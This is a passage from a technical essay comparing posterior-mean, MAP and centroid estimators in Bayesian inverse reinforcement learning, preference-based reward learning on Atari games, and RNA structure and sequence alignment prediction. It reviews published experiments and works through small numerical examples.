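where x is the prompt, a is the answer, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of each answer stays within a factor of exp(η) of its probability under the reference model. A small error in the estimated reward therefore changes the policy only slightly. Without the penalty, it could switch the policy from one answer to another.

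Wu and colleagues study an algorithm that refits the reward model after every comparison and acts directly on the new fit. They prove that its total regret over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. Earlier methods with the same guarantee added a bonus for uncertain answers, which often takes a lot of computation. In simulations, the simple algorithm performed about as well as the more elaborate ones.

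The result assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates, and the objective includes the penalty. The bound for general preferences also contains a factor of exp(η), which is about 3 when η is 1 and 22,000 when η is 10. When there are few data and the best fit is poor, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't remove it. In the four-action example, suppose the reference policy picks each action equally often and η is 0.1. The penalised policy for R1 then picks A 41 percent of the time, and its expected reward is 1.67 instead of −2, which is still below the 1.86 expected from picking at random.

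### What the peak depends on

The MAP estimate can change even when beliefs hardly change. Suppose the designer of the four-action example replaces R1 with two nearly identical versions, in which A is worth 10 and 9.9, and gives each a probability of 0.20. R2 is now the most probable candidate at 0.35, so an assistant that acts on the MAP estimate switches from A to D. The mean reward for A moves only from −2 to −2.02, and an assistant that acts on the mean still picks B. When there are very many candidates, even the most probable one can have a tiny probability, as happens in sequence alignment.

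Continuous rewards have the same problem in another form, because the location of a peak in probability density depends on the scale. Let w measure how much the commuter dislikes changing trains, and suppose the posterior for the logarithm of w is a standard normal distribution. It peaks at 0, which gives an estimate of w = 1. The density of w itself peaks at 0.37, because an interval of a given width on the logarithmic scale covers a narrower range of w when w is small, so the same probability is packed more tightly there. If changing trains saves time worth 0.5, the assistant recommends the direct train under the first estimate and the route with a change under the second, even though its beliefs about the commuter are identical.

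The median of w is 1 on either scale. The mean depends on which quantity one averages, but a policy's value is linear in the rewards, which is a reason to average the rewards themselves. There is no similar reason to prefer one scale for the mode.

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that one can rewrite any model so that any chosen setting of its parameters becomes the MAP estimate. A reward model's parameters are neural network weights, which matter only through the scores they produce. A natural remedy is to look for the most probable function instead, which Qiu and colleagues do by adding a correction for how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. In a small regression test, the corrected method found more probable functions and made better predictions on new data.

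With neural networks, the correction can favour trivial solutions that have infinite density. The designer also has to choose the inputs on which to compare functions, and the most probable function may be no closer to the posterior average than the uncorrected estimate is. Qiu and colleagues used an approximation for larger networks. Ordinary MAP estimation often matched its accuracy, but the approximation tended to give more reliable confidence levels. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) instead proposes using geometry to define a density that doesn't depend on the choice of parameters, and then taking its peak.

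Even with a better-behaved density, choosing its peak needs a justification. The usual one is the textbook link between the peak and all-or-nothing loss. Bassett and Deride give a counterexample showing that this link can fail, but they also prove that it holds if the region where the posterior density exceeds some level is bounded and has a nonempty interior. Posteriors with a single peak meet this condition. So does any continuous posterior over rewards confined to a fixed range, as in many IRL problems.

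The justification is therefore often mathematically sound, but minimizing all-or-nothing loss is a strange aim for an assistant because it penalizes every wrong estimate equally, whether the estimate leads to a slightly worse train or to the worst action available.

### Choi and Kim's case against the mean

Choi and Kim argue that the MAP estimate is nevertheless the better choice for IRL. The posterior mean minimises a squared error integrated over all reward functions, including infinitely many whose optimal policies contradict the demonstrations. In their view, these reward functions can shift the mean so far that its optimal policy contradicts the demonstrations too. The MAP estimate is a single point on the posterior, so these reward functions cannot shift it in this way.

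They illustrate the argument with five states in a row, s1 to s5. Action a1 moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a2 always sends it back to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to choose a1 everywhere. The learner is given the three zero rewards and a demonstration of a1 in each state, so it has to infer only the rewards of s1 and s5.

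Choi and Kim use Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards and confine both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. The policy for the posterior mean chooses a2 in s1, against the demonstration. With a uniform prior, it chooses a2 in both s1 and s2. The policy for the MAP estimate matches the demonstrations with both priors.

The example depends on how the learner models mistakes. If a policy is optimal under two reward functions, it is also optimal under any weighted average of them, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The reward functions that make a policy optimal therefore form a convex region, and a mean taken only over that region stays inside it. The mean can leave the region only if the posterior includes reward functions under which the demonstrated actions are mistakes, as it does under the Boltzmann model.

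In the chain, if a step off either end leaves the agent where it is, choosing a1 everywhere is optimal when the reward of s5 is at least 3.9 times that of s1. If the expert never errs, as in Qiao and Beling's model, its choices rule out all other reward functions. With a uniform prior, the mean reward over the remaining functions is about 0.09 for s1 and 0.67 for s5, a ratio of nearly 8, so the assistant would choose a1 everywhere.

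The priors also favour the MAP estimate more than they seem to. Each Gaussian has a variance of 1, so restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 cuts off most of it. The peaks of the priors stay at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but their means move to about 0.47 and 0.54. So before the first demonstration, the mode is already exactly right, while the mean is so far outside the region that five choices by a possibly careless expert are not enough to bring it inside.

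Under those beliefs, choosing a2 in s1 is reasonable, because there is a substantial chance the expert made a mistake there. If the designer knows the demonstrations contain no mistakes, the better remedy is to build that knowledge into the likelihood, for instance by raising β.

### The gridworld and car race tests

Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger problems. The first was a set of gridworlds divided into regions, with one reward weight for each region. The agent's moves failed 30 percent of the time and sent it in a random direction. The learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps, and the results are averages over ten such data sets. They computed the mean with Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method, using the same likelihood and priors as for the MAP estimate. The Gaussian prior was the distribution that generated the true weights.

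| Prior | Grid | Weights | Distance from true weights, mean | Distance, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
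| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim's conclusion that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the mean on both measures holds only with the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four cases, and in one of them its policy also lost less value (0.35, against 1.63 for the MAP policy).

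The commuter example suggests why the mean came closer with a uniform prior. Without the Gaussian term, the slope after three direct trains is 3(1 − p), which is always positive, so the most probable x is at the upper edge of the permitted range. If the range is −5 to 5, the MAP estimate is 5, while the mean is about 3. Stronger preferences always make consistent behaviour a little more probable, and a uniform prior gives weaker preferences no extra weight to offset this.

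The other algorithms in the same test confirm that distance from the true weights is a poor guide to the quality of a policy. On the smallest problem, maximum margin planning came within 0.85 of the true weights but lost 10.74 in value. A version of policy matching was 3.77 away from them and lost only 0.15.

The stronger evidence for the MAP estimate is that it lost less value in seven of the eight cases. The results with the Gaussian prior are especially puzzling, because acting on the exact mean minimises expected regret when the prior and likelihood are right. At least one of these conditions must have failed, or the averages are too noisy to show the effect.

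The likelihood was probably wrong, because the demonstrations came from an expert following the optimal policy, while the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes. As in the chain, the posterior then includes reward functions that the expert's behaviour should have ruled out. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a more basic objection, that a likelihood built from Q-values may not update beliefs rationally. It argues that designers should check this for each problem.

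Slow sampling is another likely cause. In Choi and Kim's timings, the sampler took much longer to settle than gradient ascent. They report no results for the mean on the largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 weights. On the smallest problem, the mean lost more value with the correct Gaussian prior (2.21) than with the uniform prior (1.38). An accurate mean shouldn't do that on average, so the sampler may have stopped too early.

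Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, such as 0.54 against 0.45, because each figure averages only ten data sets and the table gives no margins of error. Even so, the results suggest that a designer with little computing time may well do better with a good approximation to the mode than with a bad approximation to the mean.

Each of the car race's 3,150 states combined the car's position and velocity. The five reward weights covered reaching a goal, leaving the track, and driving on the track at zero, low or high speed. Choi and Kim designed one expert who preferred low speed and another who preferred high speed. Both estimates led to the optimal policy for the slow expert, but they differed for the fast expert.

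| | Fast expert | Mean | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on reaching the goal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Weight on high speed | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Average steps to the goal | 20.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Average steps at high speed | 12.4 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

Both estimates made the weight on high speed about three times too large. The mean's weight was slightly larger in proportion to the goal, and its car stayed on the track at high speed for longer, so a small difference in weights led to a large difference in behaviour. Choi and Kim report the number of steps, not the value lost, so the test measures how closely each car imitated the expert. They also chose the expert's weights by hand instead of drawing them from the prior. The mean's guarantee applies to an average over the prior, so the mean can do worse for a particular person.

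Later work has repeated Choi and Kim's conclusion without these qualifications. For example, *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) cites them as showing that the posterior mean may be a bad choice. It adds that both methods had been limited to problems small enough to list every state in a table.

### The mean and the mode in Atari games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison possible on video games. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked demonstrations. It computes each demonstration's return under a candidate reward function and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the rankings, so it can evaluate a candidate without solving a planning problem.

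The method first trains a neural network to summarise each screen of the game in 64 numbers. It then fixes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. Because the summaries of the demonstrations never change, the method computes them once and reuses them for every candidate reward function. It draws 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. With the older likelihood based on Q-values, a single sample would take more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor.

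Brown and colleagues gave the method 12 mediocre demonstrations of each of five Atari games. They trained one policy on the mean reward function and another on the MAP estimate, and measured the policies' true scores over 30 plays. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, made the same comparison on the same games and demonstrations.

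| Game | 2019, mean | 2019, MAP | 2020, mean | 2020, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

The MAP estimate did better in four of the five games in 2019, but the mean did better in three of the five in 2020. The 2020 version trained its network on additional tasks, such as predicting the next screen, and scaled the reward weights differently. In some games, these changes affected the scores more than the choice of estimate did. In Enduro, the MAP score fell from 570 to 135, while the mean's score barely changed.

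Both versions also compared their results with T-REX, an earlier method that finds only a maximum likelihood estimate. In the 2020 version, the mean beat T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders and lost in Enduro and Seaquest. The MAP estimate beat T-REX only in Beam Rider and Breakout.

A further problem with comparisons of this kind is that the scores partly reflect which policies the training algorithm happened to find. In their 2019 work on Breakout, Brown and Niekum calculated the expected return of several policies under the posterior, which is the same as their return under the mean reward function. The policy trained on the mean scored 88, the policy trained on the MAP estimate scored 2,030, and a policy that never released the ball scored 6,256. The policy trained on the mean was therefore far from the best one for that reward function. That was fortunate, because never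 releasing the ball earns no points in the real game. The inferred reward apparently gave a little credit for every moment the game continued, so doing nothing for as long as possible scored highly.

The 2020 version had the same weakness in Beam Rider. A policy that did nothing had a true score of zero, but its expected return was 103, compared with 58 for the best of four partly trained policies. The problem was visible in the lower tail of the posterior. In the worst 5 percent of the sampled reward functions, the idle policy's return was −1,557 or lower, compared with 32 or lower for the best partly trained policy.

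The same check can also raise false alarms. In Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP estimate had a true score of 401, but its 5 percent figure was −370, below the idle policy's figure of 1. The MAP policy had reached parts of the game that the demonstrations never showed, so the posterior left the quality of its play uncertain. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each policy to the rankings, with the MAP policy's game at the top and the idle one at the bottom. After they sampled again, the 5 percent figure was 289 for the MAP policy and −14 for the idle one.

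Some newer tests compare a posterior with a point estimate, but the methods they compare also differ in other ways. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested their Bayesian method on two Atari games against IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn scored slightly higher in both games, with 20.0 against 19.7 in Pong and 740 against 701 in Space Invaders, but the differences were within the margins of error. The Bayesian method was much better at predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations it had not seen. Its average log-likelihood for those actions was −2.1 in Pong and −5.2 in Space Invaders, compared with −12.4 and −9.0 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's single estimate was enough to play the games well, but it often gave high probability to the wrong action.

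## Centroid estimators in sequence alignment and RNA structure prediction

The mean reward function is itself a reward function, so an assistant can plan for it directly. Molecular biologists face a similar choice, but they can't use the average of the candidates. If the evidence is evenly split on whether two parts of a molecule bind to each other, the average is half a bond, which a biologist can't draw. For decades, they usually reported the most probable answer. In 2008, Luis Carvalho and Charles Lawrence proposed the centroid estimator, which picks the allowed answer with the fewest expected errors.

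### Alignments and folded molecules as strings of digits

A human gene and the corresponding mouse gene descend from one ancestral gene. Since the two lineages split, mutations have changed some letters of the DNA, deleted others and inserted new ones. An alignment is a proposal about which letters of the two sequences correspond. If the human sequence is ACGT and the mouse sequence is AGT, the natural alignment pairs the two As, the two Gs and the two Ts, and leaves the C unpaired.

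We can write this alignment as a string using a grid with one row for each human letter and one column for each mouse letter. A cell is 1 if the alignment pairs its two letters and 0 otherwise, so the rows are 100, 000, 010 and 001. Many ways of filling the grid are not alignments, because each letter can have at most one partner and pairs can't cross.

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotides, A, C, G and U, that folds back on itself where nucleotides can pair up, mostly A with U and G with C. These pairs make up the RNA's secondary structure, which affects, for example, how efficiently a cell makes protein from a messenger RNA. The structure's string has one digit for every two positions that might pair, or 4,950 digits for a chain of 100 nucleotides. Each nucleotide can again have at most one partner. Most prediction programs also exclude crossing pairs, known as pseudoknots, although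 real molecules sometimes contain them.

Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics*, treat both problems as choosing one string from an allowed set, given a probability distribution over the set. For RNA, the distribution can come from thermodynamics:

P(θ) = exp(−E(θ)/kT) / Z

where θ is a structure, E(θ) its free energy, T the temperature, k a constant and Z the sum of the exponentials over all structures. This is the McCaskill model. It has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, with low energy in place of high value. The traditional prediction, the structure with minimum free energy, is therefore the mode. Alignment programs give points for similar letters and deduct points for gaps. The same exponential turns these scores into probabilities, so the highest-scoring alignment is also a mode.

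### How little the most probable answer can represent

Two sequences of only 20 letters have about 138 billion possible alignments. An RNA of n nucleotides has about 1.8ⁿ possible structures, according to *SeqFold*, which is more than 10²⁵ for 100 nucleotides. With so many candidates, even the most probable one may have a probability close to zero.

Webb-Robertson, McCue and Lawrence (2008), in *Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment*, aligned 20 human genes with their rodent counterparts. They also aligned the DNA in front of the genes, which contains the promoters that help control when a gene is active. The most probable alignments had probabilities from 10⁻³⁷ down to 10⁻²⁴⁹. Ding, Chan and Lawrence (2006), in *Clustering of RNA Secondary Structures with Application to Messenger RNAs*, found a similar pattern in 100 human messenger RNAs. The minimum free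 energy structure had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the shortest molecule (425 nucleotides) and about 10⁻¹⁴¹ for the longest (8,458 nucleotides).

An answer can be good even if its probability is tiny. Suppose a string has 1,000 digits and the best guess for each is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The most probable string then has a probability of 0.00004, but a random draw from the distribution differs from it in only ten places on average. The genes in Webb-Robertson and colleagues' test were somewhat like this, being so similar in humans and rodents that most of the probability lay close to the best alignment.

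The mode is a poor summary when most of the probability lies far from it, and using all-or-nothing loss does not prevent this. For each of 100 messenger RNAs, Ding and colleagues drew 1,000 structures from the distribution and clustered them by similarity. In 57 of the molecules, the minimum free energy structure belonged to a cluster with less than half of the probability. In one of these, it resembled none of the 1,000 sampled structures.

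### Minimising the expected number of errors

Carvalho and Lawrence replaced all-or-nothing loss with Hamming loss, the number of positions where two strings differ. Let pᵢ be the marginal probability of pair i, meaning the total probability of all the strings that contain it. If a prediction y includes the pair (yᵢ = 1), it is wrong there with probability 1 − pᵢ. If it leaves the pair out (yᵢ = 0), it is wrong with probability pᵢ. The expected loss is therefore

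E[L(θ, y)] = Σ [yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ)pᵢ]

Each term depends on only one digit of the prediction, so one can minimise the terms separately. Including a pair reduces the expected loss exactly when 1 − pᵢ is less than pᵢ, so the prediction that minimises it includes every pair with a marginal probability above one half.

A molecule might have three possible pairs, none of which rules out another. The string 111, with all three pairs, has probability 0.28, and the strings 000, 100, 010 and 001 have probability 0.18 each. Each pair occurs in 111 and in one of the single-pair strings, so its marginal probability is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. This is below one half, so the centroid is 000.

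| Prediction | Posterior probability | Expected Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 0.18 each | 1.46 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 111 | 0.28 | 1.62 |

The mode, 111, has the highest expected loss of all eight strings. It is exactly right 28 percent of the time and otherwise contains at least two false pairs. Even strings such as 110 and 101, which have zero probability of being right, have a lower expected loss.

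Because the digits are only 0 or 1, an error and its square are equal, and the expected Hamming loss can also be written as

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The first sum doesn't depend on the prediction, so the centroid is the allowed string closest to the mean of the distribution. Here the mean is (0.46, 0.46, 0.46), which is not a structure. *Bayesian Centroid Estimation for Motif Discovery*, which uses the centroid to locate binding sites in DNA, describes it as more like a median than a mode. For a single digit, the median is whichever value has more than half the probability.

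Splitting R1 into two near-copies changed the MAP estimate in the four-action example. Such a split barely affects the centroid, because the centroid is computed from marginal probabilities, which sum over both copies.

### When the consensus is not allowed

The consensus estimator chooses the better value at each position separately, while the centroid estimator chooses the best string from the allowed set. If the consensus string is in that set, it is also a centroid.

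In alignment and RNA folding, the consensus, which contains every pair with probability above one half, is always a valid solution. Each rule allows at most one of a given set of pairs. For example, a nucleotide can have at most one partner, and at most one of two crossing pairs can be present. The probabilities of pairs that exclude each other add up to no more than 1, so two of them can't both exceed one half. A program can therefore collect all the pairs above one half without checking whether they fit together. Carvalho and Lawrence proved a result of this kind for the centroid, and Hamada and colleagues extended it to a wider class of loss functions.

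Other rules break the guarantee. If exactly one of three pairs must be present and each is equally likely, each has a marginal probability of one third, so the consensus is 000, which is forbidden. The three allowed strings are all centroids, each with an expected loss of 4/3, compared with 1 for the forbidden consensus.

Webb-Robertson and colleagues note that their centroid alignments may also violate a common convention in sequence alignment, under which a gap in one sequence may not directly follow a gap in the other. An algorithm can find the best alignment that obeys the convention, but that alignment's expected loss is at least as high as the centroid's.

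Evolutionary trees are another case. Hamada and colleagues represent a tree as a set of divisions, where each division is the two groups of species left by cutting one branch. The consensus keeps every division with a probability above one half. This always gives a valid tree if a fork may have any number of branches. But if a biologist insists that every fork split in two, a tree of n species needs exactly n − 3 divisions, not counting those that separate a single species from the rest, and the consensus may contain fewer.

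### Weighing missed pairs against false ones

Hamming loss counts a missed pair and a false pair equally. Users often don't. Someone planning an experiment to test each predicted pair may want a long list, whereas someone building further calculations on the structure may prefer a few reliable pairs. Hamada and colleagues let the user set this balance with a number γ. Their γ-centroid estimator maximises the expected value of

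TN + γ TP

where TP is the number of true positives, the pairs that the prediction correctly includes, and TN the number of true negatives, the pairs it correctly leaves out. Including pair i gives an expected gain of γpᵢ, and leaving it out gives 1 − pᵢ. Including it is better when

pᵢ > 1/(γ + 1)

At γ = 1 the threshold is one half, and the γ-centroid is the ordinary centroid. At γ = 2 the threshold drops to one third, so all three pairs in the example pass and the answer is 111 again. Its expected gain is 2 × 3 × 0.46 = 2.76, compared with 3 × 0.54 = 1.62 for 000. The answer switches from 000 to 111 at γ = 1.17. No range of γ makes one or two pairs the best answer, because all three have the same marginal probability.

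Hamada and colleagues also consider a score with separate rewards for true positives (α₁) and true negatives (α₂) and separate penalties for false positives (α₃) and false negatives (α₄). The best prediction for this score is still a γ-centroid, with the four values combined into the single parameter γ = (α₁ + α₄)/(α₂ + α₃). For example, if the penalty is three points for a missed pair and one for a false pair, and each true positive or true negative earns one point, γ is 4/2 = 2.

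### Maximum expected accuracy

Biologists usually judge predictions with ratios such as sensitivity, the share of true pairs that are predicted, and positive predictive value, the share of predicted pairs that are true. The F-score combines the two as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also takes true negatives into account. Raising γ tends to increase sensitivity and lower positive predictive value.

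Optimising such a ratio is much harder than optimising a weighted sum, because the expected value of a ratio depends on which errors occur together, and the marginal probabilities don't contain that information. The three-pair example has few enough strings to check by hand. The expected F-score is 0.55 for 111, 0.46 for a string with two pairs and 0.32 for a string with one, so maximising it gives the same answer as γ = 2. For a real RNA, a program would have to list all the structures or approximate the calculation with a sample.

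Designers therefore tend to optimise γ instead. CentroidFold, which predicts RNA structures with the γ-centroid, uses a default γ fitted to molecules with known structures. The best γ depends on the probability model. Hamada and colleagues found that it was larger for CONTRAfold, whose parameters are trained on known structures, than for the McCaskill model. *Prediction of RNA secondary structure by maximizing pseudo-expected accuracy* tests a way to choose the prediction automatically, by maximising an approximation to the expected MCC or F-score. This method did slightly worse than the γ-centroid with the McCaskill model and slightly better with CONTRAfold.

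These methods all follow the principle of maximum expected accuracy, which is to choose a score that reflects how people will judge the prediction, then make the prediction with the highest expected score. The mode also fits this principle if only an exact match counts.

Small differences between scores can matter. CONTRAfold's own prediction rule counts nucleotides instead of pairs. A nucleotide earns γ points if the prediction gives it the right partner and one point if the prediction correctly leaves it unpaired. Suppose two nucleotides each have a partner elsewhere in the molecule. Pairing them with each other earns nothing, but neither does leaving them both unpaired, so the score doesn't penalize the false pair. The γ-centroid score does, because the false pair removes one true negative.

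Hamada and colleagues conclude that CONTRAfold's rule is biased when predictions are scored by counting correct base pairs. They report that the γ-centroid always did better in their experiments when both rules used the same distribution. They developed the γ-centroid themselves, but their argument about the score doesn't depend on these experiments. They make a similar criticism of an alignment method that maximises a measure called alignment metric accuracy, but add that it is the right method for doing well on that measure.

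### Finding the best allowed string

When γ is above 1, the threshold is below one half, so two pairs that exclude each other can both pass it. Suppose γ is 4, so the threshold is 0.2. Nucleotide 5 pairs with nucleotide 20 with probability 0.45 and with nucleotide 12 with probability 0.40. Nucleotide 14 pairs with nucleotide 20 with probability 0.30. The pair 5–20 excludes both of the others, but 5–12 and 14–20 can occur together.

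Hamada and colleagues show that including a base pair with probability p changes the expected gain by (γ + 1)p − 1, which is 1.25 for 5–20, 1.00 for 5–12 and 0.50 for 14–20. Taking the most probable pair, 5–20, rules out the other two because it shares a base with each, so the total would be 1.25. The other two together give 1.50, so a program has to compare combinations of pairs.

Dynamic programming does this without listing every structure. It solves the problem for short stretches and reuses the answers for longer ones. For an RNA, let M(i, j) be the best total for the stretch from nucleotide i to nucleotide j. It is the largest of four values:

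- M(i + 1, j), if i has no partner in the stretch
- M(i, j − 1), if j has none
- M(i + 1, j − 1) + (γ + 1)pᵢⱼ − 1, if i and j pair with each other
- the largest value of M(i, k) + M(k + 1, j) over all k, if the stretch divides into two independent parts.

The program fills in a table from the shortest stretches to the whole molecule, then traces back the choice that gave the best total at each step. Alignment uses a simpler version, in which the best total for the first i letters of one sequence and the first k letters of the other is the largest of M(i − 1, k − 1) + (γ + 1)pᵢₖ − 1, M(i − 1, k) and M(i, k − 1).

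Similar recursions compute the marginal probabilities by summing over the options instead of taking the largest value. For both problems, computing the γ-centroid takes time of the same order as computing the traditional prediction. Doubling the length of an RNA multiplies the time by about eight, and doubling the lengths of both sequences in an alignment multiplies it by about four. Evolutionary trees are harder because their marginal probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, and Hamada and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the γ-centroid when γ is above 1.

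The recursions can also draw samples from the posterior. Webb-Robertson and colleagues first sum over all alignments and then trace back at random, choosing each option in proportion to its share of the sum. The resulting alignments are independent, unlike successive samples from PolicyWalk.

A thousand samples are usually enough to estimate marginal probabilities, even when the set of candidates is enormous, because the error depends on the number of samples and not on the number of candidates. Ding and colleagues drew two separate sets of 1,000 structures for one messenger RNA. The sets had no structure in common, yet they gave very similar base-pair frequencies and centroids.

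### One prediction for several distributions

Related RNAs from different species often share a structure, and a biologist may want to predict it from an alignment of their sequences. Each sequence has its own probability distribution over structures, but there is no distribution for the common structure.

Hamada and colleagues score a common structure y against the true structure of each sequence and add up the scores. If there are K sequences and G is the score for one of them, the expected total is

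Σₖ Σ_θ P⁽ᵏ⁾(θ) G(θ, y) = K Σ_θ P̄(θ) G(θ, y)

where P̄ is the plain average of the K distributions. The best common structure, which they call the representative estimator, is therefore the best single prediction for the average distribution. This holds for any score G, as long as the total is a sum. With the γ-centroid score, the program only has to average the marginal probabilities. If a pair has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three sequences, the average is 0.6, and the common structure includes the pair at γ = 1.

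That pair is probably wrong for the third sequence. The sum gives every sequence equal weight and allows a gain for one to offset a loss for another. If the distributions described the preferences of different people, a designer would have to justify this separately.

*LinAliFold and CentroidLinAliFold* describes a faster successor to CentroidAlifold, the program that applies this method. CentroidAlifold and its successor both mix the pair probabilities of the individual sequences with probabilities calculated for the whole alignment, using weights the user can set.

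A related method uses other sequences as evidence about how two sequences align. Suppose a model aligns a human letter with a mouse letter with probability 0.4, but aligns each with the same rat letter with probability 0.9. Matching them through the rat letter gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Averaging this with the direct probability gives 0.605, enough to include the pair. The alignment program ProbCons uses a calculation of this kind. The calculation is approximate because it treats the three alignments as independent, although any two of them constrain the third. Hamada and colleagues note that working with the exact distribution takes far more computation.

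### Measured gains

Several of the published gains are in how well a prediction represents the posterior. Webb-Robertson and colleagues calculated a 95 percent credibility limit for each alignment, which is the Hamming distance from the alignment within which 95 percent of the posterior lies. They scaled it so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no pairs in common. For the 20 stretches of DNA in front of the genes, the limits ranged from 0.29 to 0.91 for the centroid and from 0.37 to almost 1 for the most probable alignment. The centroid's limit was lower in all but one case. For the genes themselves, the difference was negligible.

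In the 100 messenger RNAs that Ding and colleagues studied, the centroid was on average 36.9 percent closer to the sampled structures than the minimum free energy structure was. The gain was about 27 percent when the minimum free energy structure belonged to the largest cluster, and 39 to 50 percent when it didn't.

These results partly follow from the definition, because the centroid minimises the average distance to the posterior. The size of the gap is informative, but it doesn't show whether the posterior is right. Even the centroid's narrower limit was above 0.5 for 17 of the 20 stretches in front of genes, so neither alignment deserved much trust.

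Webb-Robertson and colleagues cite 1995 work by Miyazawa that introduced what are now called centroid alignments and compared them with protein structures measured by X-ray crystallography. Structural predictions based on these alignments quite consistently had smaller errors than those based on the highest-scoring alignments. For DNA, the developers of the alignment program LAST found that the γ-centroid reduced the number of falsely aligned letters.

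CompaRNA, an online benchmark of RNA structure prediction, compares CentroidFold with Sfold, which Hamada and colleagues describe as using the ordinary centroid with the McCaskill model.

| Measure | CentroidFold | Sfold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted pairs | 1,264 | 1,077 |
| Sensitivity | 0.639 | 0.544 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| MCC, all pairs together | 0.641 | 0.541 |
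| MCC, average with 95 percent interval | 0.722 ± 0.091 | 0.647 ± 0.099 |

The benchmark's positive predictive value excludes predicted pairs that are absent from the known structure but compatible with it. Counting these pairs as errors lowers the value to 0.54 for CentroidFold and 0.46 for Sfold.

Changing γ alone probably doesn't explain CentroidFold's lead. A lower threshold usually increases sensitivity and reduces positive predictive value, but CentroidFold did better on both. The programs may also have used different probability models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. The intervals around the average MCC also overlap.

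The choice of model is unsettled. Hamada and colleagues say that the CONTRAfold model performs best for RNA structures. *Comparative Study of Single-stranded Oligonucleotides Secondary Structure Prediction Tools* tested CentroidFold only with the McCaskill model, on the grounds that earlier work by Sato and colleagues had found that this combination worked best.

Many prediction tools now offer more than one kind of estimate. *RNAalifold* describes software that added a centroid structure to its existing predictions for aligned RNAs. Biologists also use different estimators together. *From benign to pathogenic variants and vice versa*, a study of mutations near splice sites, used both minimum free energy and centroid predictions to check whether a particular nucleotide was paired. *In silico and in vitro analysis of the impact of single substitutions* combined CentroidFold and CONTRAfold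 with IPknot, which extends CentroidFold's approach to structures with pseudoknots.

### Posteriors with several clusters

The centroid can be misleading when the probability is concentrated in several distinct structures. Suppose the only possible structures are 110, 101 and 011, where each digit shows whether a particular base pair is present, and each structure has a probability of one third. Each pair then has a marginal probability of two thirds, so the centroid is 111. Its expected loss is 1, compared with 4/3 for each of the three possible structures, but it is certain to be wrong. Hamada and colleagues call such a combination "chimeric" and warn that its free energy may be very high, making it physically implausible.

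With γ above 1, two clusters are enough to cause the problem. Suppose one fold, with probability 0.55, contains pairs a and b, and another, with probability 0.45, contains pairs c and d. Pair d conflicts with a, but c is compatible with both a and b. At γ = 2 all four pairs pass the threshold of one third, and the best allowed combination is a, b and c, which is the whole of the first fold plus half of the second. At γ = 1 the threshold is one half, which no pair found only in the less probable fold can reach, so the answer would be just a and b.

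Real molecules often have several clusters. In 43 of the 100 messenger RNAs that Ding and colleagues studied, no cluster had more than 70 percent of the probability. Most of the molecules had five clusters or fewer, and longer molecules did not have more clusters on average. One version of the messenger RNA for dystrophin, a muscle protein, had three clusters, with probabilities of 0.754, 0.161 and 0.085. The minimum free energy structure was in the second largest. The largest cluster has local folds where the second largest has long-range pairs, and switching between them would mean breaking and re-forming 113 pairs.

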